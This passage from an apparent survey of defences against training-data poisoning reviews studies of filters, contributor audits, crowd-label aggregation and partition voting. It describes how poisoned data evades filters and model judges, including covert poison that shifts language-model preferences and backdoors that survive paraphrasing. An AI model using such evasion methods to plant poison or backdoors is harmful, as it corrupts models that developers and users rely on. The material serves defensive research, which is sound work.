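A filter that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it. In 2018, Koh and colleagues tested five filters and found that none of the existing attacks they tried could get past them. They then designed new attacks to evade those filters. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, even with the filters in place.

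One weakness was that the filters learned what was normal from a dataset the attacker had helped to write. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings and typing mistakes, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned records so that each one passes. The defender also could not rely on removing the records that the trained model fitted worst, because poisoned records can fit a poisoned model quite well.

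The experiments favored the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. They also used simple linear classifiers, and a person reading the records might have noticed some of the poisoned ones. It seems fair to assume attackers know the method, since most filters are public, but few outsiders would have a copy of everyone else's records.

### Poison that looks ordinary

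Koh and colleagues' attackers had to work around particular filters. *Phantom Transfer* raises a harder problem, because its poisoned records seem to contain nothing for a filter to find. Draganov and colleagues used datasets of short, ordinary answers to general questions, but these datasets made models favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They tested the same filters that had caught every record in the known backdoor dataset.

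None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records. The word-frequency filter flagged between 4.1% and 5.4%, depending on the target and on whether the researchers had tuned it to the attack. It also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it hardly did better than chance. When the judge was given no information about the attack, it flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned records, compared with 7.8% of the clean dataset. When the researchers gave it the target, the method and the identity of the model that had written the answers, it still flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned records.

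The team then trained models on what was left and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind. The success rate is the share of answers that named the target. Models trained on clean data stayed near zero. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the results after each defence were:

| Defence applied before training | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
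| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
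| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

SPECTRE is a later method related to spectral signatures that uses statistics less sensitive to outliers. Isolation Forest scores a record by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. Random removal is the baseline for the other rows because it shows what happens when a defender discards records without knowing anything about them. Most of the filters did little better than random removal, and several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

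Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites every answer, was the most effective of the main defences. It cut the attack's success rate in the Reagan test from 78% to 24%, so Draganov and colleagues seem too harsh in calling its effect marginal. But the attack still had some effect for every target, and for the UK its success rate was higher than after random removal. Paraphrasing was also less effective for the larger GPT-4.1, where the success rate for Reagan was still 60%.

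The classifier in the last row was trained on real poison from the same four attacks, which is far more information than a real defender would have. It completely stopped only the Stalin attack. It had learned little from its training, as it sorted records into five categories correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A better classifier might stop more of the poison.

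The main tests also used datasets in which every record was poisoned. This matters a lot for spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for an unusual minority, because there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from. It matters less for the word-frequency filter and the judge, which don't need a clean majority. The team also tested a backdoor version in which half of 50,000 records were clean, and the backdoor survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge. But that is still far more poison than the 1% in the running example.

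Dilution also seems to help against this attack. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records had about the same effect as a set of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so the share of poisoned records mattered more than their number. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the number mattered more. If the result holds more widely, a developer with plenty of clean data from other sources has some protection against this kind of poison even when no filter can detect it.

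The answers were all short because the researchers had disguised the datasets as training for conciseness. The attacks changed only a model's stated preferences, and nobody formally tested whether human readers could spot the poison. The results show that a filter can catch every poisoned record in one attack and almost none in another, but not how often attackers would evade filtering in a mixed dataset. Draganov and colleagues recommend using provenance records and audits of the finished model alongside data filters.

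### A test with crowd-sourced records

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) uses a more realistic mixture. It considers a contributor who sends poisoned records so that the finished model will reveal other people's training data. The dataset contained 100 poisoned records and 5,040 benign ones, all about mathematics, so about 2% was poisoned.

They tested three detectors of unusual text, running each on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together. After removing duplicates, they set each detector to flag 2% of the records. They based this threshold on the true poison rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also asked a language model to judge each record on criteria including relevance, safety and treatment of private information. Five of these ten configurations caught no poison.

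The measure they report is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *r* (another name for the true positive rate) as

F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*).

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and is low if the detector catches few of the poisoned records or if few of its flags are right. The best result was 0.378, from a detector called CVDD run on only the responses. It caught 39% of the poisoned records, and 37% of its flags were right. The same detector caught none of the poisoned records when run on only the instructions, and 14% when run on both parts together. Before an attack, a defender would have had little reason to choose only the responses.

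The judge did much worse, with an F1 of 0.024. It caught 4% of the poisoned records, and fewer than 2% of the records it flagged were poisoned, so picking records at random would have worked about as well. Furukawa and Oprea explain that the poisoned records resembled normal, relevant training examples and contained none of the harmful content the judge screened for.

The weak scorer in the running example, with its 30% true positive rate, is therefore a fair example. A scorer that caught 39% would still leave about 305 poisoned records, though it would produce far fewer false alarms if it were as precise as CVDD was here.

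### Comparing records with one another

If attackers can disguise whatever a filter looks for, defenders might do better to look for something an attack can't work without. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) applies this approach to datasets of images paired with text. A small number of poisoned records can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. They must therefore have something in common, which may show up when a defender compares records across the whole dataset, even if each one looks normal.

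TraceGuard uses public models to turn every image and text into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. One of its six measures finds the ten images most like a record's own image and checks whether their texts resemble the record's text:

*S*(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ ⟨*e*(*yᵢ*), *e*(*yⱼ*)⟩,

where the sum runs over the *k* = 10 nearest images, *e*(*y*) is the list of numbers for a text, and the product in angle brackets measures how similar two texts are. A low value means that the record's text doesn't fit its image's neighbours. Other measures make the comparison in the opposite direction, count repeated phrases, or test whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better.

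The program ranks all the records on each measure and combines the results into five rankings. For each record, it counts how many of the five place it in their top 10%. It then looks for a group of records on which the rankings agree, refines that group, and removes it. The group's size determines how much is removed, so the defender doesn't need to know the poison rate. The defender also doesn't need to train the model first. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, at least up to about 600,000 records.

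Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best earlier filter compared removed 46.9% of the poisoned records and 23.0% of the clean ones. After models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, 13 of the attacks had a measured effect of 1% or less. If TraceGuard removed the same share of poisoned records in the running example, eight would remain.

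A filter that performs well on average can still fail against a particular attack. In one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned records, but the attack success rate stayed at about 94%. When Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned records that the filter had detected, the rate was 79%. It fell below 2% when they removed all the poisoned records, so the few that the filter missed were enough to keep the attack working. Filtering could also reduce performance on clean tasks, which fell by 14 percentage points in another case.

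The team also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard worked and adapted the images, the text or both. In two attacks, the filter still caught all the poison after the text was changed. In one of these, changing the images as well cut detection to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. As the theory predicts, the attack had to give up most of its influence to evade the filter. A third attack fits the theory less well. Changing its text weakened it considerably, but detection fell to 13% and its success rate after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%.

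TraceGuard has more trouble when poison is rare. Li and colleagues found that it missed the poison at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%. The running example's rate of 1% falls in that range, so the optimistic figure of eight remaining records may not apply to it. Too few poisoned records may not form a pattern large enough to stand out from coincidences in clean data.

Those coincidences also cause false alarms. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the records when they all came from one source, and 20% when they came from several. Real collections usually have many sources, and a small source with its own style could lose a larger fraction of its records than the others. Li and colleagues warn developers not to treat a removed record as proof that its contributor meant harm.

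## Judging all of a contributor's records together

One flagged record is weak evidence about the person who sent it, but the evidence gets stronger as more of that person's records are flagged. In the running example, the scorer flags 5% of clean records, so an honest contributor who sends 50 records can expect 2.5 flags (50 × 0.05). A malicious contributor who sends 50 records and has them flagged at a rate of 30% can expect 15 (50 × 0.3). The developer can therefore keep the same weak scorer, count each contributor's flags, and remove everyone who has too many.

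### How the flags add up

If each of *n* records has the same chance *q* of a flag, the probability that a contributor gets at least *t* flags is

P(*X* ≥ *t*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from *j* = *t* to *n*, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* records from *n*. With a threshold of nine flags, this comes to 98% for a malicious contributor and 0.08% for an honest one. The average results are far better than those of record scoring:

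| | Removing each flagged record | Removing contributors with nine or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records left, out of 500 | 350 | 9 |
| Clean records lost, out of 49,500 | 2,475 | 37 |
| Share of removed records that were poisoned | 6% | 93% |

The developer would catch all ten malicious contributors about five times in six. An attack that needs 250 poisoned records would succeed only if five of the ten escaped, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. Lowering the threshold to seven flags would catch 99.7% of malicious contributors, but it would also remove about 12 honest contributors instead of perhaps one.

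Grouping helps because the gap between the expected numbers of flags grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation grows only with √*n*. If everyone sent just 10 records, a threshold of three flags would catch 62% of malicious contributors and wrongly remove 1.2% of honest ones. For a scorer with true positive rate *r* and false positive rate *f*, catching about 98% of malicious contributors while removing about 0.1% of honest ones takes roughly

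*n* ≈ [(3.1√(*f*(1 − *f*)) + 2.1√(*r*(1 − *r*))) / (*r* − *f*)]²

records from each person. That is about 43 for the scorer in the running example.

The number of records needed from each contributor rises steeply as the scorer gets worse. Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter flags about 5% of poisoned records and 3.6% of clean ones. At those rates, each contributor would have to send about 5,500 records. If a scorer flags poisoned and clean records equally often, no number of records is enough.

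### Honest contributors who look unusual

These figures assume that flags are independent, so that one flag on an honest contributor's records doesn't make another more likely. But one person's records often share unusual features. Someone who writes in a rare dialect does so in every record, and a cheap camera blurs every photograph. In the extreme case, the scorer would flag either all of a contributor's records or none of them. Counting flags would then add nothing, because the developer would catch 30% of malicious contributors and lose 5% of honest ones, the same rates as for single records.

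A milder case is more realistic. Suppose 50 of the 990 honest contributors have an unusual style, and the scorer flags 20% of their records. The scorer's overall false positive rate could still be 5%, so a test on a random sample of clean records would not reveal the problem. But each of the 50 would have a 69% chance of reaching nine flags. The developer would remove about 35 of them, more than three for every malicious contributor caught.

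The developer can reduce this problem by comparing contributors with others who use the same language or device, though some groups will be too small for a fair comparison. It may be better to treat the threshold as a reason to look more closely at a contributor. In this case, about 45 contributors would exceed it, so reading five records from each would mean reading about 225 records, compared with 2,625 if the developer checked every flagged record.

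### Retraining without one contributor

A developer can also judge contributors without a record scorer, by measuring how their data affects the model. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for sensor networks, where an attacker can probably take over some devices but not all. The method groups records by any stored detail likely to separate poisoned data from clean data, such as the device, user account or firmware version, and then applies the idea behind Reject on Negative Impact to whole groups.

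Their main algorithm needs a trusted set. For each contributor, the defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that contributor's records. If *A*(*D*) is the accuracy on the trusted set of a model trained on *D*, the defender removes contributor *i*'s records, *Dᵢ*, when

*A*(*D* \ *Dᵢ*) > *A*(*D*),

where *D* \ *Dᵢ* means the data without those records. The removal is permanent, so the defender judges the next contributor against a slightly cleaner dataset.

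This takes about one training run per contributor. In the running example, at a minute per run, the audit would take about 17 hours, compared with 35 days for testing single records. Groups also affect the model more than single records do, so their effect is easier to measure. But each of the 1,000 contributors supplies only 0.1% of the data, so removing one may have no measurable effect. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same team, suggests picking 10 to 20 other contributors at random, training on their data with and without the suspect's, and averaging the difference over several random picks.

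### Auditing without a trusted set

Verified data may be too expensive or slow to collect, so Baracaldo and colleagues also describe an algorithm that doesn't need any. The defender randomly puts half of each contributor's records in a training set and the other half in an evaluation set. To judge a contributor, the defender again trains one model with that contributor's training records and one without them, but removes the contributor's records from the evaluation set before comparing the two models. If the model trained without the contributor's records does better, the defender removes that contributor's records from both sets.

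A small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues shows why the suspect's records must be removed from the evaluation set. They generated 200 legitimate points, each with a number *x* and a label of 0 or 1. The label was more likely to be 1 when *x* was positive, so the best boundary between the labels was at zero. They then added poisoned points from one source, some at *x* = 10 and twice as many at *x* = 1, all falsely labeled 0. Training with the poisoned points moved the model's boundary to 2.84, and removing them from the training data brought it back to −0.20.

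However, the evaluation set still contained poisoned points at *x* = 1, labelled 0. The poisoned model's predictions matched those labels, while the better model predicted 1, which counted as an error. Measured accuracy therefore fell from 82% to 78%, and the defender would have kept the malicious source. Removing that source's points from the evaluation set as well raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. A defender can do this only with a record of who contributed each point, since that record is what links the poison in the training and evaluation sets.

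### How well the audit worked

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the trusted-set version on support vector machines, a type of small classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In their main test, the attacker took legitimate points from an artificial dataset, changed their labels and moved them towards the other class. The researchers compared the audit with an improved version of Reject on Negative Impact, and with perfect detection, which removes exactly the poisoned records. These are some of the average accuracies, where 50% is no better than guessing:

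| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Contributor audit | Single-record check | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
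| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 91.4% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 72.8% | 52.2% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 50% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 70% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% | 92.6% |

The audit was most useful against heavy poisoning, where checking single records did almost nothing. But with 10% of devices compromised and 50 records from each device, it reduced accuracy from 85.8% with no defense to 83.4%. The researchers suspect that removing a whole honest device hurts accuracy, and hurts it more when devices supply more records. They advise defenders to choose the group size carefully. The results are also somewhat erratic. With 50 records per device, for instance, the audit did ten points better when half the devices were compromised than when 30% were.

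The rule itself may explain some of the wrong removals. A contributor fails if accuracy improves at all without their records, which can easily happen by chance even when the contributor is honest. The follow-up therefore adds a calibration step. The defender takes a batch of records from the trusted set, measures how accuracy changes without it, and repeats this 20 times to learn what is normal for honest data. A contributor then fails only if removing their records improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation.

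Even this threshold would fail about 16% of honest contributors if the changes follow a normal distribution, or nearly 160 people in the running example. A defender with many contributors would need a threshold that fails fewer honest ones, and would therefore miss more malicious ones. Calibration does seem to have helped in the tests, though. With 100 records per device, the original audit stopped improving accuracy once half the devices were compromised, while the calibrated audit still improved it when 70% were.

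The audit also needs a fair amount of trusted data. In one experiment with 200 poisoned points, the original version needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and about 280 for near-perfect detection. Against a different attack, on a classifier that told handwritten fours from zeros, 90 trusted points were enough for a large improvement.

The attackers in these experiments were easier to catch than many real ones. Each device sent either only poisoned records or only clean ones, so no attacker hid bad records among good ones. The attacks also lowered overall accuracy, which is what the audit measures. Like Reject on Negative Impact, the audit could miss a backdoor that leaves overall accuracy intact. The models were also tiny, and retraining a large language model once per contributor would take too much compute to be practical.

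There is less evidence for the version without a trusted set. The 2017 study illustrated it only with the simulation of 200 points and left fuller testing for later. The follow-up tested it on the handwritten digits and found that it improved accuracy when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25%, it did no better than no defence.

### Two contributors who protect each other

Removing a suspect's records from the evaluation set doesn't help if an accomplice's records are still there. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this by adding a second malicious device to their simulation. Device A sent 40 points at *x* = 5 and device B sent 40 at *x* = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Removing A's data improved the boundary, but B's points in the evaluation set then counted as errors. Accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A look honest. By placing points a little further out, B could also make an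 honest device look malicious.

B itself was still detectable because its points looked like ordinary poison. The researchers therefore recommend rechecking all the other contributors, including those already removed, whenever the defender removes one. This could raise the number of comparisons from *k* to about *k*² for *k* contributors, or from 1,000 to a million in the running example. Starting with the contributors whose records lie closest to the model's boundary should find accomplices sooner and avoid some of those comparisons.

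### What grouping can achieve in theory

These experiments were small, but mathematicians have studied how much grouping can help in general. Suppose a developer wants to learn how often people choose each of several options, such as the next word after a phrase typed on a phone. A share *α* of the contributors is malicious and can send anything. The developer's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated frequencies.

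A developer who doesn't know who sent each record can't guarantee an error below *α*, even with unlimited data. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a simple example. If every honest person chooses option A, but attackers supply 1% of the records and always choose B, the pooled data looks exactly as it would if there were no attackers and honest people chose B 1% of the time.

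The two cases look very different once the developer groups the records by contributor. If people really chose B 1% of the time, about 40% of contributors would send at least one B among their 50 records. If ten attackers out of 1,000 contributors supply all the Bs, 99% of contributors send none.

An attacker can still hide within the random variation between honest contributors. Suppose the true share of B is 50%. In batches of 50 records, an honest contributor's share will typically differ from that by about seven percentage points. Ten attackers who stay within seven points won't stand out, but together they can move the average of 1,000 contributors by only about 0.07 points. Larger batches vary less, so attackers have to stay closer to the true share to avoid standing out.

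Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, made this precise. If each contributor sends *m* records, and no honest contributor's habits differ from the overall pattern by more than *η*, the developer can reduce the error to the order of

*η* + *α*/√*m*.

They also proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many contributors. Collecting four times as many records from each person therefore halves the part of the error that attackers cause. The *η* term doesn't shrink, because attackers can always pass off their corruption as an honest difference between contributors.

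The result requires enough contributors and a malicious share below 1/900, which is far less than the 1% in the running example. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of options, so it would be useless for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

Jain and Orlitsky found a practical algorithm. For a chosen set of options, it calculates what share of each contributor's records falls in that set and compares it with the median contributor's share. Contributors close to the median get a corruption score of zero, and the others get the square of their distance from the median. While the total score is too high, the algorithm picks contributors at random, with higher scores making selection more likely, and deletes all their records. Under the theorem's conditions, each deleted contributor has at least a 95% chance of being malicious.

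Choosing which sets of options to examine is difficult because 20 options already form more than a million sets. The algorithm looks for a set on which contributors disagree more than chance would explain. It can search efficiently by comparing the actual variation between contributors with the variation expected if all their records came from the same distribution.

The method can handle any malicious share below half, although the formal guarantee only covers shares up to 40%. That guarantee is very loose for small batches. It bounds the error by 100*α*√(ln(1/*α*)/*m*), which is 0.30 in the running example, thirty times the 0.01 limit for a developer who ignores the groups. Each contributor would need to send about 46,000 records to bring the bound below 0.01.

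In practice, the method probably works much better. Jain and Orlitsky tested it on simulated data, mostly with batches of 1,000 records and 40% of the batches malicious. Its error was close to that of an estimator given a list of the batches to ignore. The most damaging attackers sent data that differed moderately from the truth, because very different data was easy to detect and very similar data did little harm.

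### Training a classifier from several sources

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) extended the theory from estimating frequencies to training models. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of a single dataset can stop any learner from approaching the best possible error, however much data there is. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner can approach that error if the data comes from separate sources and fewer than half of them are corrupt.

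Their learner compares contributors in pairs. For a given type of model, the distance between two contributors' datasets *Sᵢ* and *Sⱼ* is

*d*(*Sᵢ*, *Sⱼ*) = max |*Rᵢ*(*h*) − *Rⱼ*(*h*)|,

where *Rᵢ*(*h*) is the average error of model *h* on contributor *i*'s records, and the maximum is over all models of that type. If the distance is small, swapping one dataset for the other would make little difference to training. The learner keeps a contributor only if their data lies within a threshold of at least half of the others', then trains on everyone it keeps. Since most contributors are honest, anyone it keeps must be close to at least one honest person. A malicious contributor can pass this test, but only by sending data that does little damage.

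With *N* contributors who each send *m* records, the model's error exceeds the best possible by an amount of the order of

1/√((1 − *α*)*Nm*) + *α*/√*m*.

The first part is the usual error from learning from limited data, and the second is the error the attack adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is about 0.006 for the running example, compared with 0.14 for an honest contributor who trains alone on 50 records. Honest contributors therefore gain from pooling their data even when some contributors are malicious.

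Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if the share of malicious contributors stays the same, recruiting more people can't remove all of the damage unless each contributor also sends more records. They also proved that merging everyone's records and then applying a robust training method doesn't work, so the learner has to use the information about who sent each record.

The theorem assumes that all honest contributors draw their records from the same distribution, which is rarely true of people with different jobs, languages or illnesses. It also does not account for the computation needed to find the distances, and searching over every possible setting of a large neural network is infeasible. Finally, it limits only the model's average error, so it offers little protection against backdoors.

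### Checking people who label the same items

Crowd workers often label items that the developer supplies, so the developer can check their work more directly. The simplest check is to mix in test questions whose answers the developer knows, and stop using workers who get too many wrong. This works well against people who click at random, but less well against occasional sabotage. Someone who gives a false answer to one item in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 test questions without an error. That chance could be even higher if they learned to recognise the test questions.

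When several workers label each item, the developer can also estimate each worker's reliability from how well they agree with the others. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a confusion matrix for each worker, a table showing how often the worker gives each answer for each true label. The table can show, for example, that someone recognises cats well but often labels foxes as dogs.

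The developer knows neither the true labels nor the tables at first, so a program estimates them in turn. It might begin with a majority vote on each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that follow. Using the current tables, the program calculates the probability that item *i* has true label *k*:

*p*(*yᵢ* = *k*) ∝ *πₖ* ∏ *θₘ*(*k*, *zᵢₘ*),

where *πₖ* is how common label *k* is, *zᵢₘ* is worker *m*'s answer, and *θₘ*(*k*, *z*) is the chance that this worker answers *z* when the truth is *k*. The product runs over the workers who labelled the item. The program then updates each worker's table by counting their answers, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

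Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, that one worker is right 90% of the time, and that two others are right 60% of the time. The first worker answers "cat" and the others answer "dog". A majority vote gives "dog". Dawid and Skene's method gives "cat" a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "dog" a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the item is a cat with 80% probability. The method can also use the answers of a worker who is always wrong on yes-or-no questions, by reversing them.

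Test questions and reliability estimates work well together. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, fixed the true labels of items in a trusted subset and used workers' errors on those items to set the starting values of the workers' confusion matrices. This makes it harder for a large group of bad workers to pull the estimates towards their own answers.

The method assumes that workers make their mistakes independently for any given true label, as *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) states in its version of the formula. Workers who collude on the same false answers break this assumption. Their agreement looks like reliability, so the program may give them more weight. The method also needs several answers to each item. It wouldn't work in the running example, where everyone sends different records, unless the developer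 paid other people to relabel some of them.

### Workers who earn trust and then use it

A single attacker can exploit reliability estimates too. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied workers who give numerical answers, such as a temperature or the strength of emotion in a text. One method they attacked combines the answers in a weighted average and gives worker *u* the weight

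*wᵤ* = log(total distance for all workers / distance for worker *u*),

where distance means the squared difference between a worker's answers and the combined ones. Workers who stay close to the consensus gain influence over it.

Fang and colleagues had a program choose the most damaging answers for the malicious workers, while keeping each one within the range of honest answers. On items where an attack had little chance of success, these workers answered much like everyone else, which raised their weights and gave them more influence over the items they could shift. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers, so a developer who removed the lowest-weighted workers would have removed honest ones.

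In a dataset of 700 texts, 38 honest workers rated emotions on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% of workers malicious, the attack produced an average squared error of 93.69 on the target texts, equivalent to about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. That is a substantial shift, given that the setup put only one malicious worker alongside the ten honest ones on each text.

The attackers knew the aggregation method and every honest worker's answers. Such knowledge is realistic for public weather reports but less so for a private labelling project. The attackers did less damage when they could see only some of the answers. The experiments covered only numerical answers, though Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar weaknesses when the answers were categories.

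They tested two defences. The first sorts the answers to each item from lowest to highest, divides them into four or five groups, takes a weighted average in each group and uses the median of those averages. This gives extreme answers much less influence. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the combined answers most. It resembles the audit Baracaldo and colleagues proposed, but doesn't require a measure of accuracy.

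Both defences substantially reduced the errors. Removing influential workers was more effective, but the researchers gave that method the number of malicious workers, which a real developer wouldn't know. The median defence didn't require that number, but it weakened as the number of attackers grew. With 30% of workers malicious, its error on temperature forecasts was still 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees after taking the square root.

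### When there is no correct answer

Language model developers train models on the preferences of annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual checks don't carry over well to this kind of labelling, because annotators differ and there is no true label to compare their choices with. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses test questions to give annotators a reason to take more care, instead of only correcting bad data afterwards.

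Another response is to adapt Dawid and Skene's method. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator and a hidden "true" preference for each pair of answers, and it allows for annotators who give adversarial labels. The paper notes that this preference need not be the one objectively correct answer, but the method still has to treat some disagreement as error. On a controversial subject, it could therefore give an honest minority a low reliability score.

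These choices can greatly change the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback. This flipped the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many annotators answer without holding a real opinion, and that developers then mistake noise for human values.

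The size of the change shows how much a few decisions about individual annotators matter, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Consistency is also a poor test of honesty. Someone paid to promote a brand could choose the answer that praises it every time, and would look more consistent than an honest annotator who was tired or undecided. Test comparisons involving that brand might expose the paid annotator, but only if the developer had included some.

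## Limiting how much any contributor can change the model

Auditing contributors means deciding whether to keep each person's data, and a wrong decision can discard honest data. A developer can instead train in a way that limits how much any one contributor can change the model, without working out who is malicious. Everyone's records stay in the training set, including the poisoned ones. The developer still needs to know which records came from the same contributor.

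### One model per contributor

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, train a separate image classifier for each contributor. Each classifier learns from that contributor's labelled images and from everyone else's images without their labels. This is semi-supervised learning, in which unlabelled examples help a model learn what images have in common, so it needs fewer labels. All the classifiers then label each new image, and OpinionRank, a method for extracting a reliable label from unreliable ones, combines their outputs.

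Suppose a malicious contributor pastes a small patch onto photographs of cats and labels them "aeroplane". That contributor's classifier learns to connect the patch with aeroplanes. The other classifiers also receive the patched images but not the false labels, so they aren't trained to make this connection, and the backdoor affects only one vote.

Dawson and colleagues tested this with five contributors, of whom one, two or three were malicious. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, and the honest contributors supplied the rest in equal shares. The attackers put a trigger on every image they sent and changed every label to their target class. With one attacker, the average accuracies over five runs were:

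| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean images | Ordinary training, triggered images | One model per contributor, clean images | One model per contributor, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The two methods used different networks, which probably explains why the defended model did better even on clean photographs. A fairer comparison is how much the trigger lowered each model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 75 percentage points for the ordinary model and zero for the defended one.

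With three attackers among the five contributors, accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images was still at least 92.5%. But the attackers had different triggers and target classes, so they never voted together. Every label an attacker sent was the same, so its classifier probably gave that label to almost any image. Two honest classifiers that agree can outvote three that each name a different class. If the attackers had shared a trigger and a target, they would have had three of the five votes, but the experiment doesn't test that case.

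The design would also need a lot of computation for the running example, because it would take 1,000 training runs, each using all 50,000 records but only 50 labels.

### Voting by groups

A developer with many contributors can put them in groups and train one model per group. This is a small change to the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which was designed to limit the effect of single records. The original method computes a number from each record to assign it to one of *k* groups, trains a model on each group alone, and returns the models' most common answer. It also fixes the order of the records and the random seeds, so changing one group's data leaves the other models unchanged.

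This makes it possible to prove how much corruption an answer can withstand. Assume the worst, that a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of its group's model. The attacker can then take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer can't change as long as the number of corrupted groups is no more than

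⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer subtracts one more vote before halving.)

Suppose 25 models vote on a picture, with 18 for "cat", five for "dog" and two for other animals. "Cat" leads "dog" by 13 votes, so the answer can withstand six corrupted groups. If an attacker switched six votes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" would still win by 12 to 11, but switching a seventh would reverse the result.

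The developer doesn't need clean data to use this guarantee. If the votes of possibly corrupted models split 18 to 5, and no more than six groups contain poison, then clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the models might all make a mistake that poison didn't cause. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't cause errors in a model trained on clean data.

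How many malicious contributors it takes to corrupt six groups depends on how the developer forms the groups. If each contributor's data stays in one group, the 18–5 vote withstands six malicious contributors, however many records they send. If Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents all came from one account, they would affect only one vote.

If the developer scatters records at random, one contributor's 50 records will reach about 22 of the 25 groups on average, and the guarantee will cover no contributors. An attacker may also be able to choose which groups their records reach. For images, Levine and Feizi's program chose the group by adding up the pixel values, so an attacker who knew this could pick an image's group by changing a pixel or two, and seven well-placed records would be enough to break the guarantee.

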